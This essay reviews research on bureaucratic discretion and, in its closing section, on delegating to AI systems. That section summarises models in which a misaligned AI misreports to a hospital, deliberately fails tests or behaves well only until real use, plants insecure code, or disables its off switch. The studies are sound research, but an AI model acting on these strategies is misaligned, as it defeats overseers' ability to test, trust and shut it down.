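But people who know an industry well often work for it or receive money from it, so excluding them may leave out the best-informed advisers. Committee members may also leave the hard work to one another. Szalay describes a 2001 model by Li in which a committee can reduce this problem by demanding stronger evidence for the decision it prefers. A committee inclined to approve a drug, for instance, would approve it only if the evidence was strong. Its members then have more reason to look for that evidence,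 but they will sometimes reject a drug they think is probably worth approving.

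## What happened when officials were given more or less discretion

To measure the effect of discretion, researchers need cases where officials' freedom changes but their jobs and skills don't. Governments in Pakistan and India let economists create such cases in experiments. Elsewhere, researchers have compared agencies that already differ, or followed officials through changes of government. Most of these studies measure performance, such as the prices officials paid or the projects they finished, and very few measure whether officials learned more.

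### Buying supplies in Punjab

Every government office in the Pakistani province of Punjab has a procurement officer, who buys things like printing paper and cleaning products. Before a seller is paid, the officer must send the paperwork to the Accountant General, a federal agency with an office in each district. Its staff can ask for more documents and hold up the payment until they are satisfied. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, worked with the provincial government to test the effect of giving these staff less power.

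The researchers assigned 688 offices at random to four groups, and 587 took part. Officers in the autonomy group received 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash, roughly a tenth of an average office's budget, to spend without the Accountant General's prior approval. For their other purchases, the monitors could demand only the documents on a list issued by the government. Auditors could still examine all the spending after the financial year ended. Officers in the bonus group competed for prizes of up to two months' salary for getting good value, and three-quarters won something. Another group got both autonomy and bonuses, and a control group got neither.

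The researchers compared prices across 21,503 purchases of 25 simple goods, using detailed records of what each office bought. Autonomy lowered prices by 8 to 9 percent, and officers did not switch to cheaper varieties or buy different quantities. Bonuses alone lowered prices by about 3 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

Bandiera and colleagues explain this with a model in which officers and monitors can each be good or bad, where "bad" means corrupt or lazy. They illustrate it with the following prices for an item that a supplier would willingly sell for 100.

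| | No monitor | Good monitor | Bad monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Bad officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

In the table, a good monitor lowers the price by 10 when the officer is bad, but a bad monitor raises it by 35 when the officer is good, either by demanding a bribe or by delaying payment so long that sellers charge more. If half the officers and half the monitors are bad, removing the monitors lowers the average price by 10. If only one monitor in ten is bad, removing them raises it by 2. Bonuses may have achieved so little because turning a bad officer into a good one saves 13 under a good monitor but only 3 under a bad one.

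To test this, the researchers gauged how bad each district's monitors were by the share of purchases they approved in the last month of the financial year, when offices were about to lose any unspent money. Autonomy had no effect on prices where that share was below about 22 percent. Above that level, it lowered prices by about 13 percent on average, and by as much as 20 percent under the slowest monitors. Bonuses, by contrast, lowered prices by about 6 percent where monitors approved purchases promptly, and had no effect where monitors left nearly half until the last month.

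The researchers had not planned this comparison when they registered the experiment, so it is less certain than the average effect. The result did hold when they used another measure of the monitors' behavior, and when they accounted for officers who submitted their bills late. If the result is right, the ally principle should be applied to the monitor as well as the official. An official with imperfect aims may still deserve more discretion if the person who would otherwise control the decision is worse.

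Much of the gain seems to have come from expertise that officers already had but had not been using. Prices were lower from the start of the year, and the effect did not grow, whereas it probably would have if officers had been gradually learning the market. Officers with autonomy also cared less about finding sellers who would give them credit or help them deal with the Accountant General, so they could presumably buy from sellers they already knew to be cheaper.

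In a survey at the end of the experiment, officers with autonomy also reported spending 16 percent more time on procurement than the control group. They may have spent some of that time researching prices and sellers, but nobody tested what they knew. The study is therefore evidence that discretion can increase effort, but only indirect evidence that it increases expertise.

The survey also contains an example of the problem that Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson modeled, in which overseers reward the work they can see. Officers were much more likely to call incomplete paperwork a severe threat to their careers than to say so of overpaying. The official purpose of procurement in Punjab is value for money, but a monitor can spot a missing receipt more easily than a bad price.

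Discretion might lead to occasional scandals that an average would hide, so Bandiera and colleagues also compared the highest prices each group paid. They found that autonomy lowered those too. But they warn that the experiment held the staff constant. If the government gave all its officers this much freedom permanently, the job might attract people who wanted to exploit it.

### Choosing which factories to inspect

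In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution inspectors had discretion over which plants to visit. The state has strict emission limits and can close a plant that breaks them, but it has too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules require. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) studied what happened when the regulator did more inspections but did not choose which plants got the extra ones.

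*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, describes a study of 960 highly polluting plants, of which 481 received extra inspections and 479 served as a comparison group. Each plant in the treatment group was certain to get an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three a year. The plants that got the later visits were selected at random rather than by the inspectors.

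The treatment more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance improved only slightly. Duflo and colleagues suspected that the extra inspections were at the wrong plants, because random visits found fewer extreme violators than visits the regulator chose. When it chose which plants to visit, the regulator inspected half of them less than once a year and might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year.

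The experiment changed two things: treated plants got more inspections, and the extra ones were random. To separate the effects, the researchers built a model of how the regulator chose its targets and used the experiment to estimate it. In their simulations, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model, so it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two kinds of inspection would be.

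Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor. Its judgment can still produce such a large benefit if a few plants pollute far more than the rest, because even a rough idea of which ones they are makes inspections much more effective. Suppose one plant in twenty is an extreme polluter, and that an inspection there prevents 20 tons of pollution, compared with 1 ton at any other plant. Random inspections prevent an average of 1.95 tons each. If the regulator finds an extreme polluter on only one visit in four, its inspections prevent an average of 5.75 tons each, nearly three times as much.

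However, a regulator that rarely visits half its plants will learn little about them, and a plant that has become much dirtier could go unnoticed for a long time. Some random inspections might therefore be worth keeping for the information they produce. The experiment did not test this, because it measured how inspections affected pollution and compliance, not what the regulator learned from them.

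Kang and Silveira reached a similar conclusion about penalties. They studied water regulators in California, who punish similar violations quite differently. Most of this variation reflected differences in polluters' compliance costs rather than favoritism. A fine large enough to get one plant to repair its equipment may be too small for another whose repairs are more expensive. Kang and Silveira estimate that taking away this discretion would raise the cost of enforcement and reduce compliance among the polluters whose violations do the most harm.

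Inspectors don't always use their judgment in the public's interest. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (Pierce and Snyder) found a suspicious gap in vehicle emissions test results right at the legal limit. When the state tightened the limit, more than half of the vehicles that the change should have put at risk of failing passed immediately. The inspectors probably knew which cars were dirty, so more expertise would not have helped.

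### Civil servants in Nigeria and Ghana

*Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) covers a much wider range of government work than procurement and inspection by comparing organizations within Nigeria's civil service. Rasul and Rogger collected independent engineers' assessments of how complete 4,700 public projects were, and surveyed the responsible organizations about how they managed their staff.

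Project completion rates were higher in organizations that gave officials more autonomy and lower in those that relied more on incentives and monitoring. In an earlier working paper, Rasul and Rogger estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in autonomy was associated with an 18 percent higher completion rate, and a similar increase in incentives and monitoring with a 14 percent lower one.

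These are correlations, and causation could run the other way. Managers have good reason to watch staff more closely when projects are failing, and less need to when staff are capable. But independent engineers assessed the projects, so it is unlikely that officials with more autonomy were just reporting better results.

In *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, Rasul, Rogger and Williams matched progress reports on 3,600 projects in Ghana to a survey of management practices and found the same pattern. A later version, *Management, Organizational Performance, and Task Clarity*, found that autonomy was more strongly associated with success when the task was hard to specify in advance, while monitoring did relatively better when the task was clear. This fits the theory well, because an official's knowledge adds little when a manager can describe the right action before the work starts.

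### When buyers choose who may bid

Discretion in public procurement can also mean choosing which companies compete for a contract. In an open auction, any qualified company can bid. A buyer with more discretion can leave out companies it expects to do bad work, but it can also invite only its friends.

Italian public works contracts above a certain value had to go to an open auction. Below that value, buyers could more easily use a restricted auction and decide whom to invite. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (2018), by Decio Coviello, Andrea Guglielmo and Giancarlo Spagnolo, compares contracts just above and just below the limit. When buyers had more discretion, the same company was more likely to win repeatedly. That could be a sign of corruption, but the observable outcomes were no worse and may have been better. The results also held after accounting for corruption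 in the buyer's region.

Discretion had worse results in Hungary. In *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2024), Ferenc Szucs studied a reform that let public bodies avoid open auctions for contracts whose expected value was below a limit. Officials set the expected value themselves, and a suspicious number of contracts ended up just under the limit. Since buyers who wanted discretion could get it, comparing contracts above and below the limit would have been misleading, so Szucs also used the timing of the reform. He found that discretion led to higher prices and less productive contractors, and that it benefited companies with political connections.

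Buyers in both countries returned to favored companies, but for different reasons. An Italian buyer who has seen a company finish a road on time has useful information that would not count in an open auction. A Hungarian buyer who picked a company for its political connections was also using inside knowledge, but against the taxpayer's interest. So an investigator cannot judge from repeat business alone whether a buyer is using discretion well.

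According to Bandiera and colleagues, a wider comparison of countries by Erica Bosio and others in 2020 found that strict procurement laws worked in most low-income countries and did harm in richer ones. Yet loosening control helped in Pakistan, which is not a rich country. The two results are compatible because strict laws and obstructive monitors limit officers in different ways. A law that requires three quotes for each purchase limits the officer without giving anyone else a chance to demand a bribe, whereas a monitor with a veto is one more official who may be corrupt.

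### Effort under control in the laboratory

People may also dislike control itself, apart from what it stops them doing. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this with a simple game in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One participant, the agent, starts with 120 points and can give up any number of them. The other, the principal, receives two points for each one the agent gives up. Before the agent chooses, the principal can either trust the agent completely or require a minimum contribution.

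Agents gave 17.5 points on average when the principal required at least 10, compared with 23 when the principal left them free, so the principal earned 35 points instead of 46. The minimum would make a selfish agent give 10 points instead of nothing, but many agents who would have given well over 10 cut their contributions. In a questionnaire, most of those who reacted badly said they had taken the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. A minimum of 20 forced enough out of the selfish agents to make up for what the others withheld.

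Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the weaker versions of the experiment four times, with 476 participants, in *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012). They confirmed that some agents give less when the principal controls them. But the loss was usually too small to cancel the benefit of imposing a minimum, so on average control did not backfire as it had in the original study. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic, in *Legitimacy of Control* (2011), found that agents reacted less badly to control that seemed legitimate, for instance when it protected something the principal already owned or was not aimed at one particular agent.

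These experiments provide little evidence about expertise, because the agent in the game has nothing to find out and only goodwill is measured. In the models of expertise, an agency can stop learning even without resentment, because its knowledge would no longer change the policy. Schnedler and Vadovic's evidence also suggests that a statute should be less insulting than a restriction a manager imposes on a particular employee, because the statute applies to whoever holds the job.

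### Why committed officials resign

An official who loses influence can leave. Gailmard and Patty predicted that officials who care about policy would stay only if they had discretion, and later work applies the idea to presidents who make policy in the White House instead of leaving it to agencies. In *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020), the president and an official each put effort into turning an aim, such as reducing school dropout, into a workable proposal. More effort makes success more likely. The president then chooses the final policy, and the official either helps to carry it out or resigns. The process repeats after an election.

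As in Aghion and Tirole's model, a president who builds up a large White House policy staff gives officials less reason to try. This model adds the option to resign. Its officials hate carrying out a policy they oppose, and can keep "clean hands" by leaving, even though the policy will go ahead without them.

*Quitting in Protest* (Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis 2015), an earlier version of the model, sets out payoffs that can show who resigns. Suppose policy lies on a line and currently stands at 0. The president imposes a policy of −4, and there is an even chance that the next president will belong to the other party and impose 10. Pay is the same inside and outside government, so officials who resign get 0. Officials who stay gain from a policy that is closer to their ideal point than 0 is and lose from one that is farther away.

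| | Moderate official (ideal point 6) | More extreme official (ideal point 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Staying under the current president | −4 | −4 |
| Staying under a friendlier successor | +2 | +10 |
| Expected total from staying | −3 | +1 |
| Decision | Resigns | Stays |

If the successor is also hostile, the official can resign then and get 0, so the expected total is −4 plus half the gain under a friendlier president. Both officials lose the same amount under the current president, but the more extreme official would gain more under a friendlier one. The example leaves out the officials' own proposals, which give them another reason to stay in the full model.

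Moderates sometimes stay as well. An official who is more moderate than a president on the same side may accept a policy they dislike in the hope of shaping the next one. But the model predicts that many committed moderates will leave as the presidency alternates between two parties with extreme aims, so that agencies end up with officials who have strong views and officials who don't care about policy.

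Cameron and de Figueiredo conclude that presidents will centralize anyway, because it serves them in the short term. The damage mostly appears later, when an agency has fewer people willing to develop proposals. Part of that damage follows from the 2015 version's assumption that an official who doesn't care about policy always replaces one who resigns. If agencies could recruit committed replacements, resignations would do less harm. Each proposal in the model also starts from scratch, so the model describes lost initiative more than lost knowledge accumulated over time.

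### Departures after elections

Some evidence supports the prediction that officials leave when they disagree with a new president. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis used personnel records covering millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. Senior career officials were more likely to leave after a presidential election, especially at the start of a president's term and in agencies whose views were far from the new president's. Executives just below them may have stayed longer, perhaps because the departures gave them a better chance of promotion.

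This does not test whether moderates leave first, because the data measure political views by agency, not by individual. The departures also seem to have changed the civil service less than the model might suggest. In the records that Spenkuch and colleagues used to study procurement officers' political alignment, the partisan balance among career officials hardly changed when the presidency changed hands. A president may therefore lose experienced managers while the rest of the workforce changes little.

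Even senior departures are only a rough measure of lost expertise, because people who leave may have passed most of their knowledge on to a deputy, and people who stay may have stopped keeping up with the subject years ago. Mark Richardson's *Politicization and Expertise* (2019) comes closer to measuring learning itself, because it uses a survey of federal executives about their own plans and efforts. Where political appointees had taken influence over policy away from career executives, those executives were more inclined to leave and less inclined to invest in their expertise.

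The theory of hold-up predicts this pattern, and few other studies have looked for it among real officials. But the evidence comes from executives' own reports at one point in time. An executive who is unhappy at work might both complain of having no influence and lose interest in learning, whatever the appointees had done. Presidents may also politicize agencies where morale is already low. A stronger study would follow the same officials before and after they lost influence and record observable behavior, such as the training they took or the studies they commissioned.

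### Schedule Policy/Career and the departures of 2025–26

The United States is now reducing job security for some of the officials these theories are about. In October 2020, President Trump created a category of federal job, Schedule F, for career officials who influence policy. President Biden abolished it three months later, and Trump restored it in January 2025 under the name Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal employment rules, estimated that the change would cover about 50,000 positions, or 2 percent of the federal workforce. It issued the final rule in February 2026.

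Officials in these positions lose the usual procedures that protect them from dismissal and the right to appeal to an independent board. The president chooses which positions to move into the category in a separate order. The administration argues that agencies find it too hard to remove officials who perform badly or obstruct the president's policies. Trump's order does not require officials to support the president personally, but they can be dismissed for failing to carry out the administration's policies faithfully.

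By Gailmard and Patty's reasoning, the change should lead officials to learn less if they believe they might lose their jobs over policy, but not if they expect managers to dismiss only people who neglect their work. Officials who can't tell which to expect may reasonably assume they could be dismissed over policy, and spend less time on knowledge that is valuable only in their current job.

Many people have already left the government, mostly for other reasons. Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, said in November 2025 that about 317,000 employees had left during the year and about 68,000 had joined. Roughly 154,000 had accepted an offer to resign and keep their pay for several months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that federal employment fell by 327,000, or 10.9 percent, from its peak in October 2024 to January 2026.

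Most of these people left before the rule on Schedule Policy/Career became final, so they can't have been dismissed under it, although some may have expected it. The totals also include layoffs, ordinary retirements and people who took the money because they already planned to leave, so they don't show how many resigned in protest.

Measuring lost expertise takes more than counting employees. In early 2026, the journal *Science* used personnel data to identify departing government staff with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health. It found that more than 10,000 had left during 2025, about 14 percent of those employed at the end of 2024. This is good evidence that the government lost many highly trained people, but weaker evidence of how much useful knowledge it lost, because a doctorate in chemistry doesn't show how well someone understood a particular agency's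 program or whether a colleague could take over the work.

The effect on performance is also hard to isolate. If drug reviews slow down or contracts go further over budget, the cause could equally be lost expertise or fewer people doing the same work. Budgets and policies also changed in the same months. Researchers could get a clearer answer by comparing similar offices that lost different numbers of experienced staff.

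Personnel records will not identify officials who keep their jobs but stop developing their expertise. Surveys like Richardson's could identify them, particularly if they compared officials whose positions move into Schedule Policy/Career with similar officials whose positions do not.

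## Models of delegating to an AI system

Companies and governments now also delegate work to AI systems, such as programs that write software or recommend medical treatments. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) compares the users of these systems to principals, because an AI system can have information its users lack and pursue goals they didn't give it. But AI systems differ from civil servants in ways that affect which earlier results apply.

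### How an AI system differs from an agency

The hold-up problem arises in an agency because staff must put their own effort into learning a subject and may later lose the discretion that made the effort worthwhile. An AI system gets most of its general skill from training, which its developer pays for before anyone delegates a task to it, so a user who later restricts the system doesn't make it less skilled. Hold-up could still affect the developer, which might not pay to train a skill it expected customers or regulators to forbid. But a developer with many customers depends less on any one of them than an agency does on its only legislature.

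An AI system also needs facts about the particular task, and limits on its data and tools can prevent it from getting them. Suppose a regulator asks a system to recommend an emissions limit but doesn't let it read the factories' monitoring data. The system may know a lot of chemistry and still not know what cut is necessary. Like an agency that never did its research, it has not acquired the expertise it needs. This is easier to fix in an AI system, because the regulator can grant access and run the system again the same afternoon, whereas its own staff might need two years for a study.

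Developers can also shape a system's aims during training. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that an artificial agent has no inherent conflict with its principal. Misalignment arises because nobody can specify in advance an objective that rewards the right behavior in every situation, much as nobody can write a contract that covers everything. Developers can also copy a system, erase its memory and run it on the same task thousands of times.

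However, people may know less about an AI system's bias than a legislature knows about an agency's. The standard model assumes that the legislature knows *b*. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption unrealistic for AI.

The earlier pollution example shows how a hidden bias affects the best limits. Suppose an AI system knows θ and either shares the legislature's aims or wants the policy to be as wrong as possible. The legislature thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the system is hostile. Its expected loss is 0.333 without the system and 0.233 if it lets the system choose any policy between −1 and 1. The best range centered on zero is from about −0.52 to 0.52, or cuts of 19.5 to 40.5 percent, and reduces the loss to 0.146. If the chance of hostility is 50 percent or more, the legislature does best to allow the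 system no discretion.

### Choosing what an AI system can see

People can also limit the information an AI system receives. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer, such as a hospital, that asks an AI for help deciding which patients to treat. The hospital makes the final decision and chooses which facts about the patients the AI receives. Treating a patient who needs treatment is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0.

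In their example, the hospital knows from past data that 40 percent of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. It lets the AI see an attribute that divides patients into two groups, containing 40 and 60 percent of them, and asks what share of each group needs the treatment. The hospital will treat a group if the AI reports that at least half of its members need it.

In the best case, the patients in the smaller group are exactly those who need treatment, and an aligned AI reports this. The hospital treats that 40 percent and gets an average of 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but a misaligned AI reports that nobody in the smaller group does and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the report fits the hospital's data. The hospital then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and gets an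 average of −0.6. If the AI saw nothing, the hospital would treat nobody and get 0.

The hospital can limit the harm by showing the AI an attribute that picks out a smaller group. Suppose the attribute separates just under 20 percent of patients from the rest. To get the hospital to treat the larger group, a misaligned AI would have to claim that at least half of that group needed treatment. That would be more than 40 percent of all patients, so the hospital would know the report was false. The AI can therefore mislead the hospital only about the smaller group, and at worst the hospital treats just under 20 percent of patients unnecessarily.

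The table gives the average payoff per patient and the hospital's expected payoff if it thinks the AI has a 10, 40 or 60 percent chance of being misaligned. The expected payoffs are based on the best case for an aligned AI and the worst case for a misaligned one.

| What the AI sees | Best case | Worst case | 10% chance | 40% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
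| An attribute that picks out just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| An attribute that divides patients 40/60 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.20 |

Fudenberg and Liang call these choices distrust, hedging and trust. They lie on a frontier along which the hospital can improve the best case only by worsening the worst case. Between distrust and hedging, each gain of 0.1 in the best case brings a loss of 0.1 in the worst case. Between hedging and trust, the loss is 0.2, because under trust the AI can mislead the hospital about either group. The hospital should therefore choose trust if the chance of misalignment is below one-third, hedging if it is between one-third and one-half, and distrust if it is higher.

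If fewer than a third of patients need the treatment, the AI can never get the larger group treated, and each gain in the best case worsens the worst case by the same amount, all the way from distrust to trust. Suppose 30 percent of patients need treatment and the hospital will accept treating at most 10 percent of patients by mistake. It can let the AI distinguish up to 10 percent of patients from the rest, either as one group or as several smaller ones. The AI can't get the other 90 percent treated, because at least 45 percent of all patients would have to need treatment, and only 30 percent do.

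A hospital with several kinds of patient should reduce its trust in the AI for some kinds before others. In one of Fudenberg and Liang's examples, 65 percent of one subgroup and 52 percent of another need treatment. Their formula implies that the hospital should start hedging when the chance of misalignment passes 12.5 percent for the first subgroup and about 48 percent for the second. Hedging gives up more in the second, more evenly divided subgroup because the AI can then influence only 4 percent of those patients, compared with 30 percent in the first.

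In this basic version, gaining control always means giving up some competence, because any attribute that lets an aligned AI help lets a misaligned one do at least as much harm. The hospital can improve this trade-off if it knows something about the attribute itself. Suppose 30 percent of patients need treatment, and the hospital finds an attribute that may identify people who certainly need it but can't identify any group in which fewer than 16 percent do. If the attribute picks out about 16 percent of patients, the best case is 0.163 and the worst is only −0.110. The AI is then worth using even if it is as likely to be misaligned as aligned.

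The model assumes that an AI system is either perfectly loyal or completely hostile, but few are likely to be either. A system that recommends slightly too many treatments would do much less harm than the worst case, so a hospital that followed the model might withhold too much. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and repeated decisions to future work. A hospital that used the same AI for years might notice that the patients it treated weren't getting better.

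### Testing a system that can't recognize a test

If people could find out whether an AI system was misaligned before using it, they wouldn't need to withhold information from an aligned one. But a misaligned system that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) asked what testing could achieve if the system couldn't tell tests from real tasks or remember earlier tests.

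In their model, the AI chooses between a good and a bad action in each test, and again in the real task if the principal deploys it. An aligned AI always chooses the good action. A misaligned AI wants to take the bad action in the real task and gets nothing from taking it in a test. But it can't tell a test from the real task, so it has to choose the good action with the same probability in both.

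For example, suppose the good action in the real task is worth 1 to the principal and −1 to a misaligned AI, and the bad action is worth −1 to the principal and 1 to the AI. If the principal doesn't deploy the AI, both get 0. There is one test, and the principal deploys the AI only if it passes. A misaligned AI that always behaves badly is never deployed and gets 0, while one that always behaves well is deployed and gets −1. If it behaves well with probability *p* in both the test and the real task, its expected payoff is p × (1 − 2p). This is highest when *p* is 25 percent, so the AI does best by failing the test three times out of four.

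The table extends the example to more tests, assuming that the AI must pass all of them and that the principal initially thinks the AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned.

| Number of tests | Chance that a misaligned AI behaves well each time | Chance that it passes every test | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | n/a | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 0.48 |
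| 5 | 42% | 1.3% | 0.50 |

The misaligned AI behaves better as the number of tests grows, but it also has more chances to fail. With five tests, the principal does almost as well as if she knew which kind of AI she had. Chen and colleagues call this *screening*.

Tests can also have a *disciplining* effect, where a misaligned AI behaves well in the real task because the task might be a test. If the bad action is worth 9 to the AI instead of 1, the AI would be willing to behave well up to 90 percent of the time in return for being deployed. A principal who runs very many tests, and promises to deploy any AI that behaves well in just under 90 percent of them, will get good behavior about nine times in ten even from a misaligned AI. This is worth 0.8 to her, compared with 0 from rejecting the AI.

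This works only if the principal keeps her promise, as a legislature must when it promises an agency lasting discretion. Once she expects the AI to behave well nine times in ten, she would want to deploy it even if it failed the tests, and an AI that expected this would have no reason to behave well. Without a binding promise, she can do no better than screening, which needs no promise as long as the AI can't remember earlier tests. If it can remember them, she could vary the number of tests at random to keep it guessing, but Chen and colleagues show that such tests are worthless to her without a binding promise.

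The model implies that control need not reduce competence. The principal leaves an aligned AI completely free, and the only burden is running the tests. But the principal must be able to simulate the task convincingly, judge the results correctly, and prevent the AI from seeing any sign that appears only in real use. The AI may see less conclusive clues, as long as every clue also appears in some of the tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the most valuable tasks may be difficult to test. People can check a mathematical proof fairly easily, but it is much harder to judge a long-term business plan, or to simulate the years in which it would be carried out.

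*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines these weaknesses. All three researchers who developed the original testing model also co-wrote this paper. It describes a company that gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 tests before using it 10,000 times. The company worries that the assistant might deliberately write insecure code, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it is misaligned.

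If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code at random 1 percent of the time, it would almost certainly fail at least one of 1,000 tests, so after a perfect record the odds that the assistant was misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000. But an assistant that was trying to pass would misbehave less often. If it loses nothing by writing secure code and can't recognize a test, it does best to write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37 percent chance of passing every test, after which it will introduce about ten security flaws in real use. The company should therefore still think there is a 27 percent chance that an assistant with a perfect record is misaligned.

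More tests would reduce the number of flaws but leave the chance of passing at about 37 percent. In Chen and colleagues' version, more tests catch the AI because it would rather not be deployed than behave well in real use. The value of testing therefore depends on a misaligned system's preferences, which the company doesn't know.

Tests can also fail completely. If the assistant is likely enough to see something in real use that would never appear in a test, such as a verifiable record of a recent event, it can behave perfectly until then, and extra tests will reveal nothing. Even a perfectly realistic test won't help if the assistant writes insecure code that the company's reviewers can't recognize as insecure. Some systems can already recognize tests. Kovařík and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.7, an AI model from Anthropic, considered giving wrong answers to avoid a stated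 consequence, suspected that its ethics were being tested, and gave the right answers.

### When an AI system has a reason to defer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when an AI would let its user switch it off. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the user has formal authority, but the AI can disable the switch. The AI's goal is to do what is best for the user, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act without letting her intervene, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her decision.

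For example, suppose the planned action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI waits for the user to decide, and she knows what she wants, she will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The AI therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch, because it learns from her decision whether the action is good. If it were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by waiting.

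Users also make mistakes. If the user makes the wrong decision 20 percent of the time, waiting is worth 4, but at 40 percent it is worth only 2, the same as acting immediately. In this example, the AI should wait only if the user is less likely to be wrong than the AI is. An AI that is 90 percent sure of its plan should therefore wait only for a user who is wrong less than 10 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. In their formal model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the AI's reason to defer still depends on its own uncertainty and the user's reliability. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that if the user is imperfectly rational, the AI will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

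People may become less reliable supervisors if they delegate too much, because they get less practice. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that researchers at Google DeepMind recommend occasionally giving people tasks that AI could do, so that they keep the experience they need to intervene. This reverses the usual problem of expertise acquisition, because the principal, rather than the agent, may stop learning.

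Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a robot that receives an imperfect signal of its customer's wishes. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the quality of the signal. Additional uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Making a system more uncertain therefore improves both control and competence until it is as uncertain as the evidence warrants, after which developers have to give up some competence for more control.

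The model's most serious weakness is its assumption that the AI wants what the user wants. An AI with different aims might learn from the user's decision that she disapproved of its plan, but it would have no reason to care. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that, in their model, the AI can learn about the user's wishes only from her decision. If it could learn about them in other ways, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

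Their result also depends on the user knowing as much about the situation as the AI does. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption and found that in some situations an AI may do best to avoid being switched off, even if it shares the aims of a perfectly rational user.

For example, suppose an AI system looks after a company's computers and can install a software update. Only the AI knows whether the update is clean or flawed, and only the user knows whether the company has a quiet or a busy night ahead. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of installing the update in each case.

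| | Quiet night | Busy night |
|---|---|---|
| Clean update | 10 | 2 |
| Flawed update | 4 | −10 |

If the AI always asks permission, the user doesn't know whether the update is clean. She does best to approve it on quiet nights and refuse it on busy ones, for an average payoff of 3.5. The average rises to 4 if the AI installs clean updates without asking and asks only about flawed ones, which she can then approve on quiet nights. The AI acts without her permission only when the update is clean, because she would refuse a useful update on busy nights if it asked.

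In this example, a one-word report that the update was clean would solve the problem. Garber and colleagues found that more communication never makes the outcome worse when both sides play optimally. But limited communication can lead the AI to defer less, even though it narrows the gap between what the two sides know.

These results make the trade-off harder to avoid, because people delegate to experts when the experts know things they don't. Even if an AI shares the user's aims, always deferring to her can lose value. In the update example, a rule that the AI must always ask would lose an eighth of the value it could provide. However, this calculation assumes that the AI has the right aims. The model shows when such an AI should act alone but gives the user no way to tell whether hers is one. A user who isn't sure may be happy to lose an eighth of the value in return for being able to stop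 a harmful update.

### How much alignment is enough

Users often have to decide whether to delegate before they can be sure of an AI system's aims. Herrmann and colleagues argue that the decision should depend on the system's alignment, its accuracy and its *reach*, meaning the problems and options available to it. Alignment matters more when people delegate more broadly.

In one model, a principal should let an agent make every possible decision for her only under extremely demanding conditions. Even if the agent shares her values, she must have *total trust* in its beliefs, which means that whenever she learns that the agent expects a payoff of at least some amount, she also expects at least that amount. If the agent's values might differ from hers, she would also have to agree with its choices once she learned its beliefs and values. With enough possible decisions, almost any disagreement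 would matter in at least one of them.

Delegating a single kind of decision is much less demanding. Suppose the agent only has to decide whether to accept a bet on rain. The principal thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain, while the agent will say either 60 or 40 percent. She knows the agent is underconfident, because it always rains when it says 60 and never when it says 40. She would disagree with some of its choices. For example, when its forecast is 60 percent, the agent would refuse to pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, although she would know from that forecast that rain was certain. But whatever the price of the bet, she does at least as well on average by letting the agent decide as by using her own 50 percent estimate.

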